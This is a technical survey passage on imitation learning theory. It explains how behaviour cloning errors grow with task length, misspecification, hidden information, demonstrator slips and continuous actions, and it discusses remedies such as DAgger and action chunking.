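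An earlier result by Rajaraman and colleagues seems to contradict this. They studied the tabular case, in which the situations and actions are few enough to list and the imitator plays each action as often as the records show. They proved that the imitator's average shortfall shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of recorded sessions, even when the demonstrator varies. That average is taken over many possible sets of records. Some sets overstate how often clerks approve refunds and others understate it, so the errors cancel in the average, but a company has only one set and its errors remain. Foster and colleagues show that the fast rate cannot hold with even a constant probability for a single set, and they regard it as an artefact of the tabular case. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) repeats that judgement.

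### What access to the demonstrator can improve

The worst case from the same tabular work, in which errors grow with H² for every method, has |S| situations. Most of them come up with probability 1/(N + 1) at any step, so many never appear in N recorded sessions. The demonstrator's action leads to a fresh draw from the same situations, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward for the rest of the session. At each step, the imitator meets an unrecorded situation with probability of order |S|/N. Its error rate e is therefore of that order too, and H²e is of order |S|H²/N.

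Asking the demonstrator doesn't help here, because a learner that tries its own action reaches the dead end and learns nothing more in that session. It learns the most by doing what the demonstrator would do at every step, which yields the same data as a recording.

This agrees with Foster and colleagues' newer bound. The tabular analysis lets the demonstrator act differently in the same situation at different steps, so seeing how a clerk handles a complaint at step 3 doesn't help predict how the clerk will handle one at step 7. The policy therefore needs separate parameters for each step, which makes log |Π| grow in proportion to H and the newer bound quadratic too.

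This is also the case where DAgger can help most. Rajaraman and others proved in a 2021 follow-up (restated in *How To Guide Your Learner*, 2023) that DAgger's shortfall is at most of order u|S|H/N if no wrong action wastes more than u steps once the demonstrator takes over. With 1,000 situations (|S|), a million sessions (N), H = 100 and u = 2, that is 0.2 wasted steps per session, ignoring constants, compared with 10 in the worst case. Knowing in advance how the environment responds to each action also helps, but Rajaraman and colleagues show that even then no method can guarantee a shortfall below order |S|H/N, or 0.1 steps.

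With shared parameters, Foster and colleagues find no such general advantage. In their example with the rare customers, every mistake is easy to correct, yet the loss is of order H/n with or without a clerk to ask. Interaction can still help on particular tasks, and they construct three examples. In the first, the demonstrator's opening move follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second move repairs any bad opening. An imitator that works from recordings has to learn the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can learn the repair from a handful of sessions. In the second, the demonstrator also tells the learner how bad each possible action would be in the situations the learner reaches. Learning to choose actions with good ratings can then be far easier than learning to copy a complicated demonstrator, but adding the same ratings to recordings brings no such advantage. In the third,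 the learner could discover which of two rules the demonstrator follows by visiting a place the demonstrator never goes. A learner has to explore deliberately to find that place, which DAgger doesn't do. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, and present them as a start on explaining why interaction so often helps in practice.

### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues trained imitators on tasks whose length they could vary. In every experiment, the demonstrator was a neural network. The imitator started from random parameters but had the same architecture, so some setting of its parameters could reproduce the demonstrator exactly. They scaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer more total reward.

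In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for walking to the right, and in BeamRider, an Atari game, the player earns it by destroying enemies. The experiments used deterministic demonstrators and runs of 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of recorded runs, the imitator's shortfall was largely independent of run length. In BeamRider it became slightly smaller on longer runs, perhaps because each one contains more examples of the same skill.

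The Walker2d result is weaker support for the theorem than it looks. The figure's actions are continuous forces on its joints, and the imitator samples each force from a bell curve. A bell curve gives any exact value a probability of zero, so the Hellinger distance from a deterministic demonstrator is at its maximum however closely the imitator matches it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the log-loss guarantee is vacuous in such cases, so something other than the theorem must explain why the walker did well. Training on squared error instead of log-loss gave about the same performance in Walker2d, but it made the validation loss a poorer guide to reward, since some policies with nearly equal losses earned quite different rewards.

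The results for text were less clear. The task was to complete a string of three types of bracket so that every bracket closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator and imitator were both small, six-layer GPT-2-style transformers. For a given number of examples, the imitator's shortfall grew as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, because keeping track of more open brackets requires a more complicated policy, which makes log |Π| larger. They report that a rough measure of network complexity, based on the size of the demonstrator's weights, also rose with length. In a driving game with obstacles, both the complexity and the shortfall rose only a little. The explanation fits the theory, but the complexity measure is a proxy, and two tasks are a limited test. It also shows that the absence of H from the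 formula may mean little in practice, since longer documents and projects usually demand more of whoever produces them.

For language models, Foster and colleagues conclude that the growth of errors over long outputs probably comes from the data, the architecture or the optimization, and is not a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. The theorem supports the claim that there is no fundamental limit in realizable cases. It can't show that any particular model has a small session-level error, and it assumes records of the behaviour one wants to match. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if random errors contaminate the records at a constant rate per step, the number of sessions needed to match the error-free demonstrator grows exponentially with H. Realizability is just as doubtful when the demonstrators are people. The experiments ensured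 realizability by giving demonstrator and imitator the same architecture, but Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, considers it unreasonable to assume when the model is a neural network and the demonstrators are human annotators.

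## What happens when the model cannot fully copy its demonstrators?

In practice, no setting of a model's parameters reproduces a person exactly. A clerk's next action may depend on an unrecorded phone call or twenty years of experience, and no network has the same inputs and memory. The session-level guarantee of Foster and colleagues, like the guarantees for cautious imitators that hand uncertain choices back to a person, assumes that some setting does reproduce the demonstrator (the realizable case). How much of such a guarantee still holds for human demonstrators depends on whether the model is too small, lacks information that the demonstrator had, or learns from records that contain mistakes.

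### When the model is too small

Rohatgi and colleagues compare the model that training produces with the best one it could have produced. They look for training methods that guarantee

D²(trained model) ≤ C × D²(best model in the class) + statistical error

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between a model's sessions and the clerks', and the statistical error shrinks to zero as the number of recorded sessions grows. In a realizable case the best model's distance is zero, so C has no effect. In a misspecified case, C limits how much worse than necessary the copy can be when data are unlimited. For log-loss training, Rohatgi and colleagues show that C is of order H.

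Suppose, for example, that one office session in 10,000 is in Polish and that the company's small network can't master both languages. With some parameter settings, it copies the clerks exactly in English but gives the clerk's action a probability of only 0.1 at every step in Polish. With other settings, it handles both languages but departs from the clerks in 2 percent of all sessions. If the clerks never vary and sessions have 100 steps, the two versions compare as follows.

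| | English-only version | Bilingual version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with a departure | 0.01% | 2% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the clerks | 0.0002 | 0.0201 |
| Average log-loss per session | 0.0230 | 0.0202 |

The log-loss adds up over the steps, so a single Polish session adds 100 × ln 10, or about 230, to the English-only version's loss. Even averaged over 10,000 sessions, this penalty is large enough that training selects the bilingual version, which is 100 times as far from the clerks. With 1,000 steps per session, the penalty would be ten times as large, and training would select even a bilingual version that went wrong in 20 percent of sessions.

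The factor C also grows with the logarithm of W, the largest possible ratio between the clerks' probability for an action and the model's. In the example, W is 10. If the model can give zero probability to something a clerk does, W is infinite, and in the worst case C is too.

The factor of H can be avoided in principle. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, compares every candidate with every rival and limits how much a single session can count in each comparison. A Polish session would then count for at most 1 instead of 230, and the English-only version would win. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this method brings C down to a constant and, up to constants, needs no more data than log-loss training does in a realizable case. But it has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network.

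They also prove that methods that minimize a sum of per-step losses can't guarantee better than order H, however much data they have. The proof uses a narrow case, with separate parameters for each step and a best model whose squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2^(−H). To find out whether other efficient algorithms could do better, Rohatgi and colleagues studied a simple class of language models in which each token's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for this class can achieve a C that grows more slowly than every power of H. This doesn't rule out growth like the square root of H, but the best efficient algorithm they found only divides H by a constant, and it only works for a vocabulary of two tokens.

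A different measure of error gives a different dependence on length. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure both the trained model and the best model by the forward KL divergence over whole sessions. The KL divergence of a session is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at its steps, so log-loss training minimizes the same quantity that the theorem measures. For a model that shares parameters across steps and any small ε > 0, they prove that, up to constants,

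KL(trained model) ≤ (1 + ε) × KL(best model in the class) + H log(|Π|/δ) / (εn)

The length H now appears in the part of the error that more data can reduce, rather than the part that it can't. Xu and colleagues also prove that H can't be removed from the reducible part, and they conclude that the order-H factor in the Hellinger analysis is an artefact of the measure.

In the office example, both analyses are correct. The bilingual version has the smaller KL divergence, so by that measure training has picked the best model and the factor is 1. But customers still see a departure in 2 percent of sessions, when 0.01 percent was possible. Changing the measure simplifies the theorem but does not improve the assistant. The best model's KL divergence also tends to grow with session length, as Xu and colleagues point out, so a factor of 1 does not mean that the error stays constant.

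### When the demonstrator knew more than the records show

Suppose the clerks erase a customer's records in one session in 10,000, nearly always because the customer asked by phone, and the company does not record phone calls. In the data, these erasures look random. A model that copies the visible behaviour perfectly will also erase records in one session in 10,000, but it cannot tell which customers have phoned, so nearly all of its erasures will be wrongful. If the clerks wrongly erase records in one session in a billion, the model does so 100,000 times as often. Neither a larger network nor more recordings of the same kind would help. Counting erasures would not reveal the problem either, because the clerks and the model erase records equally often.

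Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that most work on imitation learning tacitly assumes the learner and the demonstrator have the same information. They give driving as an example where this assumption fails, because a person may understand more about a scene than a car's limited sensors convey.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

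A model can also go wrong when it sees everything relevant, because records show what a person did but not what prompted it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

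A numerical example shows why the usual tests miss this. Suppose the driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once every 100 seconds, for two seconds, and the light shows whether the brake was on at the previous decision. The rule "brake if the light is on" then agrees with the driver at 998 of every 1,000 decisions, and is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends. But a car that follows this rule on the road never brakes, because the light comes on only after the brake has been used.

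With enough data in a realizable case, log-loss training would reject the rule based on the light, because the driver's own policy makes no errors. The rule is more dangerous when the network can't represent that policy or the camera doesn't show what the driver reacted to, because the light may then be the best available predictor.

De Haan and colleagues found this pattern in several simulated tasks. When they printed the player's previous action on the screen of the Atari game Pong, the imitator predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite earlier results from a realistic driving game, which compared two networks that were identical except that only one saw the car's recent path. That network had the lower validation penalty (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered about half the distance, needed more human interventions, and averaged more collisions (6.49 against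 3.38). The collision counts varied so much (by 5.72 and 2.55) that they would be weak evidence without the other two measures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the tendency to repeat the previous action the "copycat problem" and describes it as widespread.

The remedy is to experiment, for example by switching the brake light on artificially and asking the driver what they would do. De Haan and colleagues train a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then look for the right subset by asking the demonstrator about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by running the network with different subsets and seeing which earns the most reward. In their tests, this took orders of magnitude fewer questions than DAgger.

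### Treating one's own actions as evidence

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that causal confusion can occur without a hidden variable. A hidden variable makes a further error possible, which *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls *self-delusion*.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records therefore show each box opened half of the time, and always a prize. An imitator that doesn't know where the prize is can only choose at random, so its chance of the prize is one half. But in the records, opening a box is always followed by a prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it opens:

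P(prize in box 1 | the demonstrator opens box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | the imitator opens box 1) = ½

The demonstrator knew where the prize was, so the demonstrator's choice is evidence of its location. An imitator trained only on the records has no basis for treating its own choice differently, even though that choice provides no such evidence. In causal inference, the imitator's action is an *intervention*, which can affect what happens next but carries no information about what was already true.

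In a longer task, the false belief can also lead to bad actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know the best machine tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent. But if the imitator treats its own choice as the demonstrator's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best by six (0.6/0.1), while the loss only divides them by three (0.75/0.25). The probability rises to 33 percent, so the imitator becomes more likely to play machine 3 again after losing on it. In one run, the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best.

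Swamy and colleagues ran a similar task for 2,000 rounds. In some settings the imitator stayed with the first machine it tried, so it was right only one time in five. Small changes in the reliability of the demonstrator or the feedback could determine whether this happened. The imitator was less likely to get stuck when the demonstrator made more errors, because a choice is then weaker evidence of which machine is right, and the imitator relies less on its own earlier choices.

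*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model answering a question about a research paper whose author it doesn't know. The model guesses "Maxwell". People who name Maxwell as a paper's author usually have grounds for it, so the text that follows usually agrees. The model therefore goes on to write as if Maxwell were the author. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured may have a related cause.

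If nobody replies to the text, hidden information need not change the overall distribution of what the model writes. A model with exactly the right probability for each next token produces the right mixture of documents, whatever the writers knew. The model's distribution diverges from the humans' when something outside the model responds, such as a customer, a search engine or a computer running the model's code. Those responses depend on facts that the model only guessed. Self-delusion is therefore a larger concern for agents than for programs that only write text.

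It is less clear how large the effect is in current systems. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small where observations soon reveal the hidden facts, and Douglas and colleagues tested their account only on small models in simple games. *LMAct* (2024), a benchmark for imitation from long demonstrations, excludes tasks with hidden information because of this problem.

More data of the same kind does not help, and neither does a more expressive model. Ortega and colleagues propose training that resembles DAgger, in which the imitator acts without knowing the hidden facts and learns to predict what a demonstrator who knows them would choose after those actions. Recordings alone can't replace the demonstrator, because once the imitator opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording no longer shows what would happen next.

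Swamy and colleagues prove that training with access to the environment can also solve the problem when the hidden fact stays fixed and becomes clear over time, and when early mistakes can be corrected. A customer's identity might meet these conditions, but an unrecorded phone call that leaves no other trace would not.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions, while conditioning on success, removes the delusion without needing a demonstrator. But the model converges on the policy that succeeds most often, which may differ from the demonstrator's, so the procedure trains it to optimize for success rather than to imitate.

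The same work describes a related error that arises when the records mix good and bad demonstrators. In a three-round card game, a player who chooses three diamonds always wins, a player who starts with a heart wins half of the time, and any other sequence loses. If the records come from people who play at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model told to act like a winner will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time. It does this even though it would play the remaining rounds perfectly after a diamond, because its first move reflects the skill of the people in the records.

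### When the records contain slips

People also act in ways they don't intend. Sriraman and colleagues model this by supposing that at each step the demonstrator takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise slips. In a realizable case, ordinary behaviour cloning converges on the recorded behaviour, slips included, at the usual rate. If clerks mistype 5 percent of entries, the assistant will too, so it does not diverge from them even though the company would prefer fewer errors.

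The difficulty begins when the company wants what the clerks meant to do. If the demonstrators' intended policy never varies, the number of recorded sessions needed for a given accuracy increases by a factor of about

(1 − η)^(−(H + 2))

For η = 0.05 and H = 100, this is 0.95^(−102), or about 187. Ignoring constants, it would take about 187 million sessions to get the guarantee that a million error-free sessions provide. The factor depends heavily on session length.

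| Slips per step | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 5% | 187 | 2 × 10²² |

In the worst case, a slip puts the session in a state an error-free clerk would never reach, and the rest of the recording is uninformative. If clerks slip on 5 percent of steps, only one 100-step session in 169 contains no slip, so very few recordings show what an error-free clerk would do near the end. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in such cases, even if it knows the slip rate and the kinds of slip. Recordings should be more informative where clerks notice and correct their slips.

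Asking the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does, removes the exponential growth. The clerk may still slip when answering, but the clerk's earlier slips no longer determine which situations come up. If the intended policy never varies and the slips are spread over many different actions, the factor of 187 falls to about 1/0.95², or 1.1. When the intended policy varies, the general guarantee grows with the square of H, so at H = 100 it is not obviously better than learning from recordings.

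### Learning from a teacher's verdict on the imitator's own answers

When the demonstrator is a model, developers can get more than a single suggested action at each step. In *on-policy distillation*, a "student" model writes its own answers, and the developer computes the probability that a "teacher" model gives to each token. Training then reduces the KL divergence from student to teacher, a direction that heavily penalizes the student for writing what the teacher almost never would. People can't supply such probabilities, so the method can bring a model closer to human behaviour only through a teacher that already imitates people.

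On-policy distillation often beats supervised fine-tuning, which is puzzling if behaviour cloning is as good as Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests. Errors in the teacher's answers are one possible explanation. Sriraman and colleagues trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that made errors at a rate of 20 percent and wrote only random tokens after its first error. Behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation both learned nothing from more than a million interactions. On-policy distillation reached perfect accuracy when the student always wrote its most probable token. With an error-free teacher, most of the methods worked, and behaviour cloning learned fastest.

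Another explanation is that the student cannot represent the teacher. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the realizable case, where the student can represent the teacher. They improved a language model by reinforcement learning and used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, which had the same architecture. On a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's performance. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and no faster than supervised fine-tuning.

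They then fine-tuned students on answers from outside the student's model family. The grade-school mathematics answers came from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95 percent of the problems, and the number puzzle answers were ready-made correct solutions. The students fell well short of these demonstrators. In the mathematics experiment, the student also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with at most 0.5 points with the realizable teacher.

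This comparison supports the view that misspecification matters, but it changes more than realizability. A teacher trained further from the student's own base model probably also writes in a similar style, which would make its answers easier to learn from. The experiment also left out on-policy distillation from the stronger teacher, but Sriraman and colleagues tested something close to it, using a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to teach one with 270 million. On grade-school mathematics, all the on-policy methods clearly beat fine-tuning, even without added noise.

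Zhang and colleagues also prove that offline training can fail for a reason other than accumulated errors. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem with a clever trick 999 times in 1,000 and with a long method once, and the student can only manage the long method. Nearly all the recorded answers are useless to the student, and in the worst case it needs about 1,000 times as many. This happens even with H = 1, when the whole answer counts as a single action. A student that writes its own answers can try the long method and learn that the teacher gives it some probability and gives wrong methods none.

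Whether imitating the teacher leads to good answers depends on what the student cannot copy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players aim at points on a plane and earn a reward for landing above the horizontal axis. The teacher aims at (−2, 2), with some scatter. A student that can move its aim only up and down settles on (0, 2) and earns the reward 97.7 percent of the time. A student whose aim must stay on the diagonal line y = x settles on (0, 0) and earns it half the time. Both students get as close to the teacher as they can, but only the second student's limitation affects the reward.

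A student can also do nearly as well as its teacher without resembling it much. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output, using problems from a mathematics competition. The student scored only 5.46 percentage points lower. But the total variation distance between the distributions of their answer lengths, grouped into bins of 5,000 tokens, was 0.30, and the distance between the distributions of the answers themselves must be at least as large. This hardly matters to a user who wants correct answers, but the safety argument depends on the copy behaving like the original, and a good test score is weak evidence that it does.

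## Why is imitating physical movement harder?

A language model picks each token from a finite list, so it can often pick exactly the one a person would have written. Angles, speeds and forces vary continuously, so an imitator can come very close to a person's movement without matching it exactly. Suppose the company also records a clerk guiding a robot arm that slides letters into envelopes. At one step the clerk always moves the arm 30 millimetres, and the imitator always moves it 30.01. The imitator never takes exactly the same action as the clerk, even though the difference doesn't matter in practice.

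The guarantees for behaviour cloning treat this near miss as a complete failure. As in the Walker2d experiment, the total variation and Hellinger distances are at their maximum, just as they would be if the imitator had swung the arm into a wall. The log-loss bound then guarantees nothing, and the per-step error e in the quadratic bound is 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data does not help. A learner given n exact samples of a curve with limited slope can get within about 1/n of the curve on average, but in the worst case it almost never hits the exact value at a new point.

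A more useful measure is how far the imitator's action is from the demonstrator's. In this section, *training error* is that distance in the situations the demonstrator visits, and *execution error* is how much worse the result is when the imitator acts on its own. The relation between them depends on whether the physical system shrinks or amplifies small differences. When the imitator slides a letter into an envelope, an error of 0.01 millimetres disappears if the envelope's edges guide the letter back into place, but grows if the letter catches and twists.

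Control theorists call a system *stable*, in the strong sense used here, if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the arm and the imitator together form a stable system, execution error is at most a constant times training error, however long the task. But an imitator can match the demonstrations very closely without forming a stable system with the arm.

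### A deviation that grows by a tenth at each step

Let x be the arm's distance from its proper path in millimetres, and u the correction that the imitator applies. In a one-dimensional example adapted from Simchowitz and colleagues,

next x = 1.1 × s × x + u

where s is either +1 or −1. With s = +1 an uncorrected deviation grows on the same side of the path, and with s = −1 it swings from side to side as it grows. The demonstrator knows s and would correct any deviation in one step by applying u = −1.1 × s × x. But a skilled demonstrator never leaves the path, so the records show x = 0 and u = 0 throughout, whichever value s has.

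Now suppose the imitator starts 1 millimetre off the path because it learned an earlier movement only approximately. Close to the path, any smooth deterministic policy responds to a deviation x with a correction of about kx, for some number k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.1 if s is +1 and by k − 1.1 if s is −1. Choosing k = −1.1 removes the deviation in one step if s is +1, but more than doubles it at every step if s is −1. The safest choice is k = 0, which lets the deviation grow by 10 percent per step in both cases.

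| Steps | Starting 1 mm off | Starting 0.1 mm off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.6 mm | 0.26 mm |
| 50 | 117 mm | 12 mm |
| 100 | 13.8 m | 1.4 m |

Cutting the initial error to a tenth delays the same outcome by only 24 steps. But under the quadratic bound, cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a task about three times as long with the same total error.

### Systems that are stable on their own

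The difficulty may not be surprising for the arm in this example, which drifts away if nobody corrects it. But the main result of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns systems that return to rest without help. Their proof uses two such systems, each with two coordinates, x and y. With one choice of parameters, the systems behave as follows when left alone.

| | Next x | Next y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 1.2x + 0.3y | −0.3x + 0.6y |
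| System B | −0.95x + 0.3y | 0.6y |

In system A, x would grow by 20 percent per step on its own, but a positive x pushes y down, and a lower y pulls x back. The demonstrator always keeps x at zero by applying a push of −0.3y, which cancels the influence of y on x. The records from the two systems are therefore identical.

An imitator that copies this push removes the link that kept system A stable, so it has to correct x itself. The demonstrator in system A would do so, but never needed to during the recordings. If the imitator responds to a deviation with a push of ax, the deviation is multiplied at each step by a + 1.2 in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. It shrinks in A only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. No value of a meets both conditions, and the best compromise, a = −0.125, lets the deviation grow by 7.5 percent per step in either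 system. The value of a that cancels the deviation in one system more than doubles it at every step in the other. Not pushing at all would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the demonstrator.

The full construction adds an opening movement that is hard to learn exactly, so an imitator trained on finite data has a small error in x. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error of any smooth deterministic imitator can then be at least of order 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling that depends on the imitator's smoothness. This factor is about 130 at H = 100 and about 17,000 at H = 200. The result covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, even one that knows the cost function. Adding the same random noise to the imitator's actions everywhere does not prevent this growth in error.

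For systems that are unstable without control, they prove growth of order 2^H for every imitator, even one with memory or abrupt changes of action, if the system has enough dimensions. Both results require that the learner isn't given the physics of the system. If it were, it could consider only policies that stabilize that system.

### Randomness, memory and wider demonstrations

In the one-dimensional example, less simple policies avoid this problem. An imitator that alternates between corrections of −1.1x and 1.1x will soon apply the right one and bring the deviation to zero. An imitator with memory can infer s from how the first deviation changes. An imitator can also choose between the two corrections by coin toss at each step. After ten steps, a deviation remains in only one run in 1,024, but in that run it is about 2,700 times its initial size.

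This kind of state-dependent randomness may be one reason *diffusion policies* succeed. They produce an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in stages. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several imitators on their difficult stable system. With ordinary behaviour cloning, execution error increased during training even as the validation loss fell. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further with *action chunking*, which means carrying out several planned actions (four or eight in this test) before observing the system again. Purely random movements beat all the learned policies, because this system returns to rest when nothing systematic disturbs it. The test was designed to be difficult, and random movement would work well in few real tasks.

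Changing the demonstrations can also help. If they spread smoothly around the usual path, they include examples of the demonstrator returning to it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning then avoids exponential growth in error, even in systems that are unstable without control. Pomerleau's shifted camera images gave ALVINN's network the same kind of information.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proposes creating this spread on purpose. A computer adds a small random disturbance to each of the demonstrator's movements but records the action the demonstrator intended. Training uses a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs. If the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances and the physics is smooth, the squared execution error is at most of order H times the squared training error on this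 mixture. On a simulated running task, one round of such data worked about as well as DAgger's repeated rounds.

This is consistent with the earlier result that random slips can make the demonstrator's intentions exponentially harder to learn. There, the records showed the slips as intended actions, and in the worst case the demonstrator could not recover from them. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones also ruined the imitator in the running task at high noise levels.

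### Rounding movements to a finite list

Engineers can restore exact matches by rounding movements. Robot controllers built like language models often divide each dimension of movement into bins and predict the bin as a token, so the log-loss bound applies to the choice of bin. But if the clerk moves the arm 30.4 millimetres and the nearest available value is 30, the imitator is off by 0.4 millimetres no matter how many recordings it learns from. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that these errors can also compound exponentially.

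*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives conditions under which they don't. The system has to be stable along the demonstrator's runs, and the imitator's probabilities must change only gradually from one situation to a similar one. For demonstrators who vary, the loss of performance is then at most of order

H√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + H²ε

where ε is the average rounding error and the other symbols are those of the log-loss bound. Only the first term shrinks with more data. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.0001 costs 1 unit of reward out of 100 on a 100-step task, and 100 out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step task.

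Some developers learn the list of available movements from data to reduce the average rounding error, but this can make the imitator perform worse. The same work gives an example of a stable system and a learned list where the average error on the demonstrator's movements is tiny, yet the imitator loses a fixed share of the possible reward, even with unlimited data. A learned list can round two nearly identical movements to very different values, so a slight deviation may lead to a large one. Fixed bins are safer because they limit the rounding error of every movement, including those the demonstrator rarely makes.

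Another remedy is to also learn a model of the environment, run the imitator inside that model from the starting situation, and then carry out the resulting sequence of actions without observing the real environment along the way. This reduces H²ε to Hε, and no method that learns from rounded recordings can do better in general. But the learned model has to stay accurate for the entire task.

### Why acting without looking helps

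Action chunking works on the same principle over shorter stretches. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10 percent per step when nothing reacts to it, but each time the imitator observes and replans, its reaction can multiply the deviation by five. If it replans at every step, the deviation may grow exponentially. If it replans every 16 steps, the deviation first shrinks to 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent, of its original size, so even after a fivefold increase it is smaller than when it started.

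*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that if the physical system is stable without feedback, and the imitator's plans would be stable in some model of the physics, then chunks above a certain length keep execution error within a constant multiple of training error for any H. Robot arms often meet the first condition, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position. The simulated runner has no such controller, and it performed much worse with chunking.

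In August 2026, two groups argued that stability is only part of the explanation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step based on what the camera showed several steps earlier. They also tried randomizing the delay at each step. All the policies learned from human demonstrations in simulation, and the table gives their success rates.

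| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libero-90 (average of 90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can (pick and place) | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Tool Hang (precise insertion) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Acting on older observations also helps, even though a delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so chunking can't owe its whole advantage to making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that older observations help because fewer errors had built up when they were made. For systems that do not amplify disturbances on their own, they prove that either chunks or a delay of k steps reduces the worst-case factor from 2^H to (k + 1)^(H/k). At H = 100 and k = 10 this is still about 26 billion, so the bound guarantees little unless k is a large fraction of the task. They attribute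 the advantage of chunks over a fixed delay to an averaging effect, since a chunking policy learns to predict each action from several different moments.

People also act on things that the current image doesn't show. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators paused after reaching the handle. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has paused, so it starts pulling at a random moment. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunking mainly compensates for this lack of memory. They trained imitators on demonstrations from a script that used only the latest two images, which the imitators also received. With at least 200 demonstrations, replanning at every step worked best. When they added human-like pauses and hidden plans to the script, longer chunks again worked better.

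They then gave two-armed robots a longer memory and trained them on about 500 human demonstrations per task. One task was to tip a single pill out of a bottle, and the other was to slide a slip of paper into a bag barely larger than the paper.

| | 2 images, chunks of 2 | 2 images, chunks of 8 | 8 images, chunks of 2 | 8 images, chunks of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pill | 50% | 75% | 90% | 60% |
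| Paper slip | 60% | 80% | 85% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 75 and 90 percent could be chance. But chunk length had opposite effects with short and long memory in both tasks, and the simulations showed the same pattern. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history usually perform badly, which they attribute to a lack of data. Both groups may be right, since the Libero tasks have only 50 demonstrations each.

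Correction data did not solve the memory problem. In a simulated furniture task, Zeng and colleagues added three rounds of 40 corrections, each starting from a point where the imitator had begun to fail. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and failures to screw in the table leg. Imitators trained on the script with pauses still got stuck aligning the leg over and over, because the corrections contained the same unexplained pauses as the original demonstrations.

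### How fast errors grow in practice

The theorems assume a rate at which deviations grow or shrink. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measures that rate on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal disturbed one action by about the size of a trained policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the deviation for 24 steps.

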